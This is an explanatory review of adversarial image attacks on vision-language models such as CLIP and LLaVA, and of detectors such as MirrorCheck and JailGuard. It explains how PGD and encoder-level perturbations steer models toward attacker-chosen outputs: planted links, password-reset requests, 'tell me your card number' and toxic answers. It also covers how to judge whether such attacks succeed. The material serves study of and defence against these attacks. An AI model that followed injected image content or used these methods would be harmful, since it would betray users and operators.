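# Testing detectors of adversarial attacks on multimodal models across attack aims and attack strengths

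## Adversarial images and the detectors meant to catch them

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to change how a machine-learning model behaves. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the model may label it a toaster or describe a scene the attacker chose. An adversarial detector is software that examines each incoming image and flags it if it appears to have been altered in this way. Researchers have built detectors for image classifiers for about a decade, and more recently for vision-language models, which take an image, usually with text, and either score how well the two match or write an answer.

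A detector's alarm has practical uses. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to an image classifier and suggested that a partly autonomous machine could respond to an alarm by leaving autonomous mode and calling a human. A chat assistant can decline to answer, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) intend with their detector in *PIP*. But a reported detection rate holds only for the attacks the tester ran, so it helps to know what an attack consists of.

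### The two kinds of model

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known model of the matching kind, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Training takes a batch of N pairs and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs get a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and the N² − N false pairings get a low one. CLIP can then classify images without further training. The user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image embedding.

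Models of the other kind write text, and most of them combine an image encoder, a connecting layer and a language model. In LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the image encoder comes from CLIP and produces a grid of feature vectors. The connecting layer, a single matrix in LLaVA, converts each one into a vector of the size the language model uses for words, and the language model processes these vectors alongside the user's question. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this layout as typical of current models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used it to join an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion, training only the connecting layer, which has 50 million. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images,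 the combined model scored 56.8%, against 42.3% when it got the questions without the images.

According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder. An attacker who cannot obtain the language model can therefore attack the encoder instead, which is usually easier to get. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that even when an attack is optimised through the whole model, the damage travels mainly through the encoder and is already present in the visual features before the language model receives them. Results on CLIP alone are thus some guide to models that write answers, but an imperfect one, since a disturbed embedding need not lead to a different sentence.

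### How small the change is

Write x for the clean image and δ for the change. The adversarial image is

x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each running from 0 to 255, and ε is a fraction of that range. A pixel value of 100 can move as follows:

| Budget ε | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
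| 2/255 | 98 | 102 |
| 8/255 | 92 | 108 |
| 16/255 | 84 | 116 |

Papers write ε in different ways, which can cause mistakes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write "ε = 8" for what most later papers call 8/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use 0.04 (about 10/255) on two of their datasets and 0.03 (slightly under 8/255) on the third.

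A shift of 8 in 255 can matter partly because the attacker moves every value at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Metzen and colleagues recount an explanation by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, which considers one unit in a network that computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs. If the attacker sets each δᵢ to ε with the same sign as the weight wᵢ, the sum rises by ε times the total of all the |wᵢ|. That total grows with the number of pixels, while no single pixel moves by more than ε. A change nobody sees can therefore have a large effect, though not everyone accepts this as the full explanation. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected that w·x itself also grows with the number of pixels.

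The budget limits only the size of the change, and two changes of the same size can have very different effects. Attacks also differ in how they change the image. One of the five attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber, instead of adding something to each pixel.

### How an attacker finds the change

Random noise within the budget rarely does much, so the attacker searches. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

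xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The loss L measures how far the model's output is from a reference answer, and here the attacker wants to increase it. An attacker who wants one particular output uses a different loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by a step α in that direction. It then applies the projection Π, which moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge, and repeats the process.

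Zhang and colleagues used a common setting, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 20 steps. A pixel that starts at 100 and is pushed upward at every step goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. Since a pixel can reach the edge of the budget in four steps, the other 16 let the search change direction as the gradient changes.

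An attack's strength depends a lot on how many steps it takes, so its budget alone doesn't show how strong it is. Mądry and colleagues took a classifier with 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. An attack of one big step reduced its accuracy to 32.7%, while PGD, which takes several smaller steps, reduced it to 3.5%.

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model's weights, which researchers call the white-box, or full-access, setting. In the black-box setting, where attackers lack this access, they commonly use transfer. They run the search on a model they do have, then try the resulting image on the target. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that such transfers can steer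 the descriptions written by current commercial models whose weights are private.

Attacks are usually weaker when transferred to a different model. Mądry and colleagues also tested a classifier they had trained to resist attacks, again with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Seven steps of PGD on its own gradients lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. The same seven steps lowered it to 64.2% when computed on the gradients of an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on those of a copy trained only on ordinary images. In that last case, the attack had altered every image, but almost none of the alterations caused an error.

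The meaning of "white-box" and "black-box" can vary between papers, because an attacker may have access to some parts of a system but not others. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the model's architecture, weights and gradients but does not know which random transformations the operator applies to the image before passing it to the model. Most detection results assume an attacker who knows everything about the model and nothing about the detector.

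### Scores, thresholds and what to count

Every detector gives each image a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compute 43 measurements of how an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts, feed them to a small network and flag the image if the output is at or above the threshold. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) generates a new image from the text that the model wrote and measures how similar it is to the original, so low similarity is suspicious. In one of its tests, the average similarity was 0.721 for clean images and 0.502 for attacked ones. Flipping the sign of the similarity gives a score where higher means more suspicious, and the rest of the arithmetic is then the same for every detector.

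Zhang and colleagues published enough numbers to recover the counts behind their percentages. They tried two attacks, one on the image encoder and one on the language model's output. They tried each with 1,000 clean images and either 1,000 or 100 adversarial ones.

| Attack on | Adversarial: flagged / missed | Clean: flagged / passed | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
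| Image encoder | 1,000 / 0 | 100 / 900 | 100% | 10% | 90.9% |
| Image encoder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 900 | 100% | 10% | 50.0% |
| Language model's output | 965 / 35 | 10 / 990 | 96.5% | 1% | 99.0% |
| Language model's output | 95 / 5 | 10 / 990 | 95% | 1% | 90.5% |

Recall is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, which is 965 out of 1,000 in the third row. The false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags, 10 out of 1,000. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, 965 out of 975. Recall and the false alarm rate are each calculated from only one group of images, so the proportion of adversarial images does not affect them, but it does affect precision. The detector has the same recall and false alarm rate in the top two rows, yet half of its alarms are false in the row with a tenth as many attacks. Attacks are probably much rarer than that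 in real traffic.

A single detector with a fixed threshold should have had about the same false alarm rate in all four rows of the table, because false alarms come from clean images, which do not change with the attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 10% false alarm rate to the mismatch between the attack they trained the detector on (the one on the language model's output) and the attack on the encoder. But the threshold, the detector or the clean images must have differed between the two attacks. Any paper that gives a separate false alarm rate for each attack is worth checking for such differences.

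Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate, so someone has to choose a balance between them. Fares and colleagues pick the threshold at which recall minus the false alarm rate is largest. This treats a one-point rise in the false alarm rate as equal to a one-point drop in recall, which seems to give false alarms too little weight if most users are honest. The other common choice is to fix the false alarm rate, often at 5%, and report the resulting recall.

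AUC avoids the choice. It is the chance that a randomly picked adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly picked clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs, the adversarial image has the higher score in eight, and the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. (The name is short for "area under the curve", the curve being recall plotted against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves.)

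A mediocre detector can have a high AUC, because AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that, for CIFAR-10 under PGD, their full detector has an AUC of 98.70% and, at 5% false alarms, a recall of 92.85%, so it misses about 7 attacked images in 100. A cut-down version with only the simplest group of measurements has an AUC just four points lower, at 94.69%, but its recall is 74.10%, so it misses about 26 in 100.

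### Why not just fix the model?

The main alternative to detection is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and trains it on the attacked images. This makes models somewhat more resistant but less accurate on clean images. The resistant classifier of Mądry and colleagues got 87.3% of clean images right, down from 95.2%, and still only 45.8% under their strongest PGD attack. For CLIP on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 59.69% accuracy on clean images and 1.15% on attacked ones. Retraining the encoder with a method called TeCoA raised accuracy on attacked images to 18.89% but cut accuracy on clean ones to 34.89%. For models that write answers, Malik and colleagues found that adversarial training of a standard model made it worse on both clean and attacked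 images unless they started from an image encoder that was already resistant.

The accuracy argument for detectors has weakened recently, though. The prompt-tuning method in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reaches 58.42% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images and raises clean accuracy to 65.96%. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) likewise reports methods that keep 64–67% clean accuracy, compared with 49–56% for the older retrained models.

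Detection still has the advantage that it doesn't require changing the model. Few organisations could retrain a model of 743 billion parameters, and customers of a closed commercial model cannot retrain it at all. An alarm also alerts the operator to a possible attack, whereas a model that is merely resistant gives no warning. However, detection adds computation. The full detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far took 29.27 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.88 for checking only the model's confidence. Each false alarm also rejects a legitimate user's image, and even a correct alarm does not supply the right answer.

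### Three things that can change

Metzen and colleagues found in 2017 that a detector trained on one attack also caught similar and weaker ones. But the attacks they describe were all meant to make an image classifier give a wrong label, no matter which one. Their result doesn't show whether such a detector would also catch attacks meant to produce one particular answer.

A detector that catches strong attacks may miss weak ones. A perturbation budget of 2/255 leaves less for a detector to find than one of 8/255, but it may still be enough to fool the model.

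The last question is what a detector does, and what it should do, when the attack fails. Zhang and colleagues label every image from the attacked set as adversarial, regardless of the model's answer. Under that rule, a detector makes a mistake when it passes a harmless altered image, though an operator who cares only about wrong answers from the model might consider that decision correct.

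## Targeted and untargeted attacks, and how their success is judged

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong or different output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose. With an image classifier, a tester can check either by looking at the label. Attacks on a model that writes sentences are harder to judge, because a sentence can be partly wrong, or can come close to what the attacker wanted without matching it.

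### The two aims, written out

An attacker can pursue either aim at the image encoder or at the text output, which makes four objectives. Write E(x) for the embedding of image x, and L(y) for the loss of a text y:

L(y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x', p)

Here P is the probability that the model gives to each word of y, given the words before it, the altered image x' and the user's question p. The loss is low when the model is likely to write y. The attacker stays within the perturbation budget and minimises one of these:

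| Where | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | cos(E(x'), E(x)) | 1 − cos(E(x'), E(x_target)) |
| Text output | −L(correct answer) | L(chosen answer) |

The encoder formulas come from *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the output formulas come from Malik and colleagues. At the encoder, the untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from its starting point, and the targeted attack pulls it towards the embedding of another image. At the output, the untargeted attack makes the right answer less likely, and the targeted attack makes a chosen answer more likely. PGD can minimise any of these four objectives by stepping against the gradient instead of along it.

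The untargeted encoder attack has a small snag at the start. When x' equals x, the similarity is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, get round this by first adding random noise with a scale of one millionth of the pixel range. (They use squared distance between embeddings instead of cosine similarity, which has the same problem.)

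Attacking only the encoder takes much less computation than attacking the whole model. In the four models that Zini and colleagues tested, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of these models, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. However, an encoder attack gives only rough control over how the model represents the image, and no control over the wording of its answer, so someone who wants a particular web address in the answer would normally attack the output.

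With CLIP-style models, the target can also be a text embedding, but the attack's success can depend heavily on the wording. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an image aimed at "A photo of an elephant" ranks first in a search for that exact phrase but far down the list for "A walking elephant".

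Targeted attacks also vary in how much of the image they try to make the model misread. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) separates global attacks, which change the description of the whole image, from fine-grained ones, which change the answer to one question and leave unrelated content alone. For example, an attacker might want the model to mistake a banana on a desk for an apple but still recognize the desk.

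### Why a chosen answer is harder to get

An untargeted attack can succeed with almost any wrong output, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific one. Suppose the correct caption is "a red bus" and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. An untargeted attack may need only to make another word more likely than "bus". If the model always writes the most likely word, a targeted attack has to make each word of the chosen phrase the most likely at its position, and most of those words may start with probabilities close to zero.

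Sun and colleagues encountered this difference when they trained a language model to turn written instructions into perturbations. In early runs they trained it on both aims together, and the untargeted attacks converged so much faster that they dominated training and spoiled the targeted ones, so they switched to training the targeted attacks first.

Zini and colleagues compared attacks at equal budgets and numbers of steps. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, paired each at random with another photograph as its target, and ran each attack for 50 steps on each model's own encoder. A separate language model judged whether each attack had worked. In the table, a budget of 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255.

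| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 93.7% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 99.8% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 29.5% | 99.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 93.0% | 1.6% | 97.1% |

The gap is large on every model. A bigger budget helped the targeted attack considerably on Qwen2.5-VL but not at all on Phi-3.5, so budget isn't always what limits the attack. Random pairing also makes the targeted task about as hard as it can be, since the target can be unrelated to the original image, such as a bedside lamp for an image of a dog in a meadow.

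Fifty steps may be too few for a targeted attack. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) gives untargeted attacks 100 steps and targeted ones 10,000. *AdPO* (2025) also uses 10,000, on the grounds that targeted attacks generally need more. With that many steps, *Robust-LLaVA* attacked LLaVA through the whole model with three target strings: a link, a request to reset a password and an insult. LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder produced the chosen string for all 25 test images and all three strings, even at a budget of 2/255. So an attacker who has the weights of an undefended model can get a chosen answer, but this takes more computation than an untargeted attack.

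Untargeted and targeted results again differ widely when the encoder has had adversarial training. *Robust-LLaVA* includes one such encoder, Sim-CLIP, and scores captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones (higher is better, and scores can exceed 100). At 4/255, untargeted attacks cut the score on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, from 106.8 to 34.6, while targeted attacks produced the chosen string in none of 75 attempts. At 8/255, the untargeted score was 15.0 and targeted attacks succeeded in 2 of 75 attempts. I would not rely on the exact targeted figures, because Malik and colleagues found in 2026 that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against adversarially trained CLIP encoders that had been retrained to take larger images.

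Many targeted attacks that failed by the attacker's criterion must still have made the caption worse. With Sim-CLIP, the average caption score under targeted attack fell from 102.1 at 2/255 to 71.7 at 8/255, although only two captions contained the attacker's string.

### Images that draw out harmful answers

Some attackers want the model to say something it would normally refuse to say, in any words. This aim is more specific than "any wrong answer" but less specific than one chosen sentence. The attacker can minimise the sum of L(y) over a set of example sentences to make the whole class of answers more likely.

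In the version that *Robust-LLaVA* tests, the set contains 66 derogatory sentences. The testers paired the altered image with harmful prompts from a collection of 1,200 and used an automatic toxicity classifier to score each answer from 0 to 1. Answers that scored above 0.5 counted as toxic. LLaVA produced 503 toxic answers with the standard encoder and 137 with the most resistant one.

These numbers are not comparable with the ones above, partly because the perturbation budget was 128/255, which makes the change plainly visible. The prompts themselves were also harmful, so some of the toxic answers would probably have appeared with an unaltered image. A fair success rate for this kind of attack has to exclude those answers.

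### Scoring a written answer

The simplest criterion for a targeted attack is an exact match. *AdPO* counts an attack as successful if the model's output contains the target string. This test is easy to reproduce and suits attacks that plant a link, but it misses paraphrases. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead has people judge whether the attack succeeded, which accounts for paraphrases but costs more and is harder to reproduce.

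Many attacks aim for a meaning rather than a specific phrase. To judge their success, testers usually compare the model's description of the altered image with a description of the target. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) does this with keywords. It labels each target image by hand with a few words, such as "kid, eating, cake", and uses a language model to check how many of them appear in the description of the altered image. It reports success at three levels of strictness, which for three keywords require at least one match, at least two, or all three.

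An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the level chosen. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) reports that its attack on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeds 92% of the time at the loosest level, 76% at the middle one and 27% at the strictest. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop for the same attack on the newer GPT-5 mini, with rates of 67%, 48% and 14%.

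Another common method is to have a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* counts anything above 0.3 as a success. That threshold seems low, given how testers tend to instruct the model. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), for example, tells it to raise the score if the texts share a topic or context, and to ignore fine detail. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports success at both 0.3 and 0.7, so readers can see how much the results depend on the threshold.

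A reported success rate can also be an average that includes partial successes. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that swap one object for another, and its judge scores a full substitution as 1, a partial one as 0.5 and none as 0. The paper reports the mean score as the attack success rate, which was 0.534 for captions written by GPT-5. This could mean that about half the attacks succeeded fully or that nearly all of them succeeded partially.

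*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of images that make the model carry out the attacker's task and the similarity of the model's answer to the target text, measured as the cosine between sentence embeddings. A higher success rate doesn't always come with higher similarity. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of images for the model InstructBLIP, with a similarity of 37.6%, and on 69.9% for MiniGPT4-vicuna, with a similarity of 51.0%. A competing attack that never succeeded against InstructBLIP still had a similarity of 18.9%, so a similarity score means little without a baseline.

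### One question per aim

Zini and colleagues use a simpler protocol. The attacked model describes the image in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, compares that sentence with a reference and answers true or false. For a targeted attack, the reference describes the target image, and the question is whether the meanings are close. For an untargeted attack, the reference describes the original image, and the question is whether the meanings differ.

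This protocol is easy to run and understand, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the wording of the questions is ambiguous. The judge should call two sentences close if they share a main "idea, object, or action", and different if they differ in one. "A dog runs on a beach" and "a horse runs on a beach" share an action but differ in their object, so a judge could reasonably answer true to both questions. A judge that interprets "different" generously would inflate the untargeted rates in the table above, and the same is true of "close" and the targeted rates.

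The other weakness is that the protocol asks only one question about each image, the one that matches the attack's aim. If an attack is meant to make the model describe a tank as an ambulance and the model describes a blurred field, the protocol records a failed targeted attack but does not record that the model no longer identifies the tank.

### VisInject: two scales for the same answer

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, grade every answer for both things. They compare the model's answer to the altered image with its answer to the clean one, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, places the result on two scales:

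| Scale | Lowest | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption: how far the answer departs from the clean one | none | slight | substantial | complete |
| Injection: how much of the attacker's target appears | none | weak (a related theme) | partial (a similar kind of content) | confirmed (the phrase itself, or nearly) |

They also measure disruption without a judge, by comparing the two texts character by character and counting the answer as disrupted if their similarity is below 0.85.

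The attack has two stages. Liu and Lao first choose a target phrase, such as "visit www.example.com" or "tell me your card number", and optimise an image for 2,000 steps so that a group of models will write that phrase in reply to many different questions. The resulting image looks nothing like a normal photograph, so they then use an existing network, AnyAttack, to convert it into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which they add to an ordinary picture.

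Liu and Lao optimised one image for each combination of seven phrases and three groups of models, which gave 21 images. They added the perturbation from each image to seven pictures, producing 147 altered pictures. The groups contained two, three and four models, and Liu and Lao asked every model in a group 15 harmless questions about each picture altered using that group. That comes to 7 × 7 × (2 + 3 + 4) × 15 = 6,615 pairs of answers.

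| Criterion | Share of the 6,615 pairs |
|---|---|
| Disrupted, by text comparison | 66.4% |
| Substantial or complete disruption, by the judge | 46.6% |
| Any injection | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Partial or confirmed injection | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| Confirmed injection | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Liu and Lao describe the gap as roughly 90-fold (66.4% divided by 0.756%). The gap is about 62-fold with the judge's figure for disruption, which seems fairer to use because the text comparison also counts harmless rewording.

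The averages hide a sharp difference between models. A third of the pairs come from BLIP-2, an older model whose answers showed no disruption. For the other three models, text comparison found disrupted answers in 98.6–100% of pairs. Excluding BLIP-2, the judge found substantial or complete disruption in about 70% of pairs and some injection in 1.1%. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 filters out the perturbation when it shrinks and compresses the image, but they have not tested this. I find it surprising that 2,205 answers showed no drift, and a fault in how the images reached BLIP-2 would produce the same result.

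The paper also argues that injections cluster on pictures of documents and screens, because the model already tends to transcribe text there. The counts support this only for the clearest injections, where the phrase or something similar appeared, which were on pictures with text. When all injections are counted, the rates are nearly the same, at 29 of 3,780 pairs (0.77%) for the four pictures with text and 21 of 2,835 (0.74%) for the three natural photographs.

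The judge agrees reasonably well with another model, Claude Opus 4.7. On 110 pairs that Claude graded for injection, Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For disruption, it was 0.64. The paper sometimes calls Claude a human labeller, but these figures measure only agreement between two language models.

VisInject's very low injection rate does not hold for targeted attacks in general. Liu and Lao think the AnyAttack stage loses much of the exact phrase, and *Robust-LLaVA* obtained exact phrases every time by optimising the picture directly. Yang and colleagues, also at 16/255, report an average success rate of 66.36% on models other than the one they optimised against. VisInject does show that an attack can disrupt most answers while almost never delivering its target, which a single success rate would hide.

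### One altered image, three verdicts

An example in *VisInject* shows how much the criterion matters. The picture is a scanned shipping bill, the target phrase is "tell me your card number", and the user says "Tell me about this image". Given the clean picture, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B correctly describes a shipping bill from Zertron Corporation. Given the altered one, it describes a bill payment receipt from "ZTEHAN CORPORATION", with an account number, a bank name, a branch and an account holder.

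| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer differ in substance from the original? | Success | The type of document and the company have changed, and bank details have appeared |
| How much of the target was injected, on the VisInject scale? | Partial success | "Account number" is the same kind of content as "card number" |
| Does the answer contain the target string? | Failure | "Card number" never appears |

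I reached the first and last verdicts by applying the criteria to the two answers; the middle one is Liu and Lao's own grade. All three are defensible, and they are answers to different questions. The attack harmed an operator who needs accurate descriptions of invoices, but it gained nothing for an attacker who wanted the user to hand over a card number.

The choice of criterion affects detector tests because some testers measure recall only on successful attacks. The altered bill would be in the test set under the first criterion but not under the third, even though the image and the detector's score would be the same.

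## Detectors that check whether the model's answer is consistent

Some detectors look for mismatches between the model's answer and the image, such as when DeepSeek-VL described an altered shipping bill as a payment receipt. They don't need examples of attacks to train on, because they rely on how the model should behave on any clean image. Its answer should fit the image, and a little blurring or cropping should not change the answer much.

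### MirrorCheck: redrawing the caption

For an input image x, MirrorCheck, the detector from Fares and colleagues, takes four steps:

1. The protected model writes a caption t for x.
2. A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new image g from t.
3. An image encoder E turns both images into embeddings.
4. The detector computes S = cos(E(x), E(g)) and flags x if S is below a threshold τ.

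The new image depends on the original only through the caption. If an attack makes the model describe a dog with a frisbee as a fire hydrant, the generator draws a fire hydrant, and the similarity between the original and new images drops. The detector compares embeddings instead of pixels because even a correct caption produces an image of a different dog in a different pose.

Fares and colleagues test a fixed version and a randomised one. To hinder informed attackers, the randomised version picks the generator and the encoders at random and adds slight noise to the encoders' weights. The table gives results for the randomised version with five encoders and the lowest noise level. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, so guessing would score 50%.

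| Model | Attack | Similarity, clean | Similarity, attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.694 | 0.494 | 93.3% |
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, query | 0.694 | 0.424 | 97.3% |
| BLIP | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.676 | 0.419 | 92.2% |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.697 | 0.443 | 92.3% |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | 0.697 | 0.399 | 90.3% |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.637 | 0.416 | 88.2% |
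| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 0.728 | 0.618 | 81.8% |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 0.734 | 0.609 | 80.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.612 | 0.523 | 65.5% |

AttackVLM is a targeted attack. Its transfer version moves the image's embedding towards that of a target image, and its query version then refines the result by repeatedly querying the victim model. Attack-Bard and Attack-MMFM are untargeted.

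An accuracy of around 90% still means many false alarms. For BLIP-2 under the transfer attack, the fixed version with one encoder flagged 88.2% of attacked images and 11.9% of clean ones. MirrorCheck is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per image. Generating the new image in 10 steps instead of 50 cuts this to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss of accuracy.

The choice of encoder can reverse the signal. With one CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, attacked images for UniDiffuser had a higher average similarity (0.807) than clean ones (0.750), and accuracy was 36.6%. The four other encoders gave 87–92% on the same attack. This is probably because the attacker had used ViT-B/32 to make the images. The attack moves the image's embedding in that encoder towards the target, and an image generated from the attacker's caption has a similar embedding. Fares and colleagues anticipate this problem and average over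 several encoders to reduce it.

### Why a failed attack passes

If an attack fails and the caption stays the same, the generator receives the same text and produces the same kind of picture. Unless the attack has also disturbed the detector's own encoder, the similarity S is about what it would have been for the clean image. MirrorCheck should therefore flag failed attacks about as often as it flags clean images. Fares and colleagues similarly note in their appendix that the similarity stays above the threshold when a small perturbation leaves the caption accurate.

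The measured recall therefore depends on how many attacks succeed. Let s be the attack success rate, r the recall on successful attacks and f the false alarm rate. Then

recall = s·r + (1 − s)·f

With r at 95% and f at 10%, recall is 95% if every attack succeeds and 52.5% if half of them do, even though the detector is the same. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ½·s·(r − f)

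### Why LLaVA and OpenFlamingo score lower

A smaller perturbation budget may explain the lower accuracy on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The attack on these two models comes from Schlarmann and Hein's *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023), which used budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. Most of the other models were attacked with AttackVLM, from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which used 8/255. Fares and colleagues do not state the budgets in their comparison, only that attack parameters follow the original implementations. If they do, the budget for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo was at most half the AttackVLM budget.

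But MirrorCheck relies on the caption rather than measuring the perturbation, and these small budgets were enough to ruin captions. When Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo on COCO, the CIDEr score of its captions fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions randomly assigned to the wrong images scored about 3.0. The lowest accuracy in the table is also for MiniGPT-4, whose attack probably had the larger budget. When Fares and colleagues applied MirrorCheck to the image classifier MobileNet, accuracy was 85.0% for a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1 and 78.0% for one with a budget of 0.3.

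Failed attacks could also explain the accuracies in the table. Suppose MirrorCheck would reach 92% accuracy, roughly its result for BLIP, if every attack succeeded. By the formula above, the table's accuracies would then correspond to attack success rates of about 76% for LLaVA, 73% for OpenFlamingo and 37% for MiniGPT-4. The low rate for MiniGPT-4 is plausible because the attack was transferred from another model, and *Chain of Attack* (2024) found that larger models resist transferred attacks better than smaller ones.

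It is less plausible for LLaVA if the attacker had its weights, since Malik and colleagues found that even targeted attacks then nearly always succeed. However, Schlarmann and Hein attacked only OpenFlamingo, and Fares and colleagues do not explain how they applied the attack to LLaVA. If they reused images made for another model, more of the attacks would have failed.

The wrong captions may also have been too similar to the right ones. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have the highest clean similarity in the table, so the problem is that their attacked images score too high, not that they caption clean images poorly. An untargeted attack can stop at a caption that is wrong but still similar to the right one. In one of Schlarmann and Hein's examples, a herd of horses became a giraffe in an enclosure. AttackVLM instead aimed each photograph at a randomly chosen caption, which usually described something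 unrelated. But untargeted attacks can also produce unrelated captions. In another of Schlarmann and Hein's examples, Japanese food became Serena Williams and her husband at an inauguration, and the untargeted Attack-Bard lowered similarity on BLIP-2 as much as the targeted attacks did.

The budgets were probably smaller, but that alone is a weak explanation. A mixture of failed attacks and nearby errors seems more likely. Fares and colleagues could have separated the two by reporting how many captions changed, and by how much.

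### JailGuard: comparing answers to altered copies

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for disagreement among the model's answers. The researchers designed it to detect jailbreaks, which draw out forbidden content, and hijacks, which make the model do some other task. They assume that an attacker has tuned the input so precisely that small changes tend to break the attack, while an ordinary request still works after such changes.

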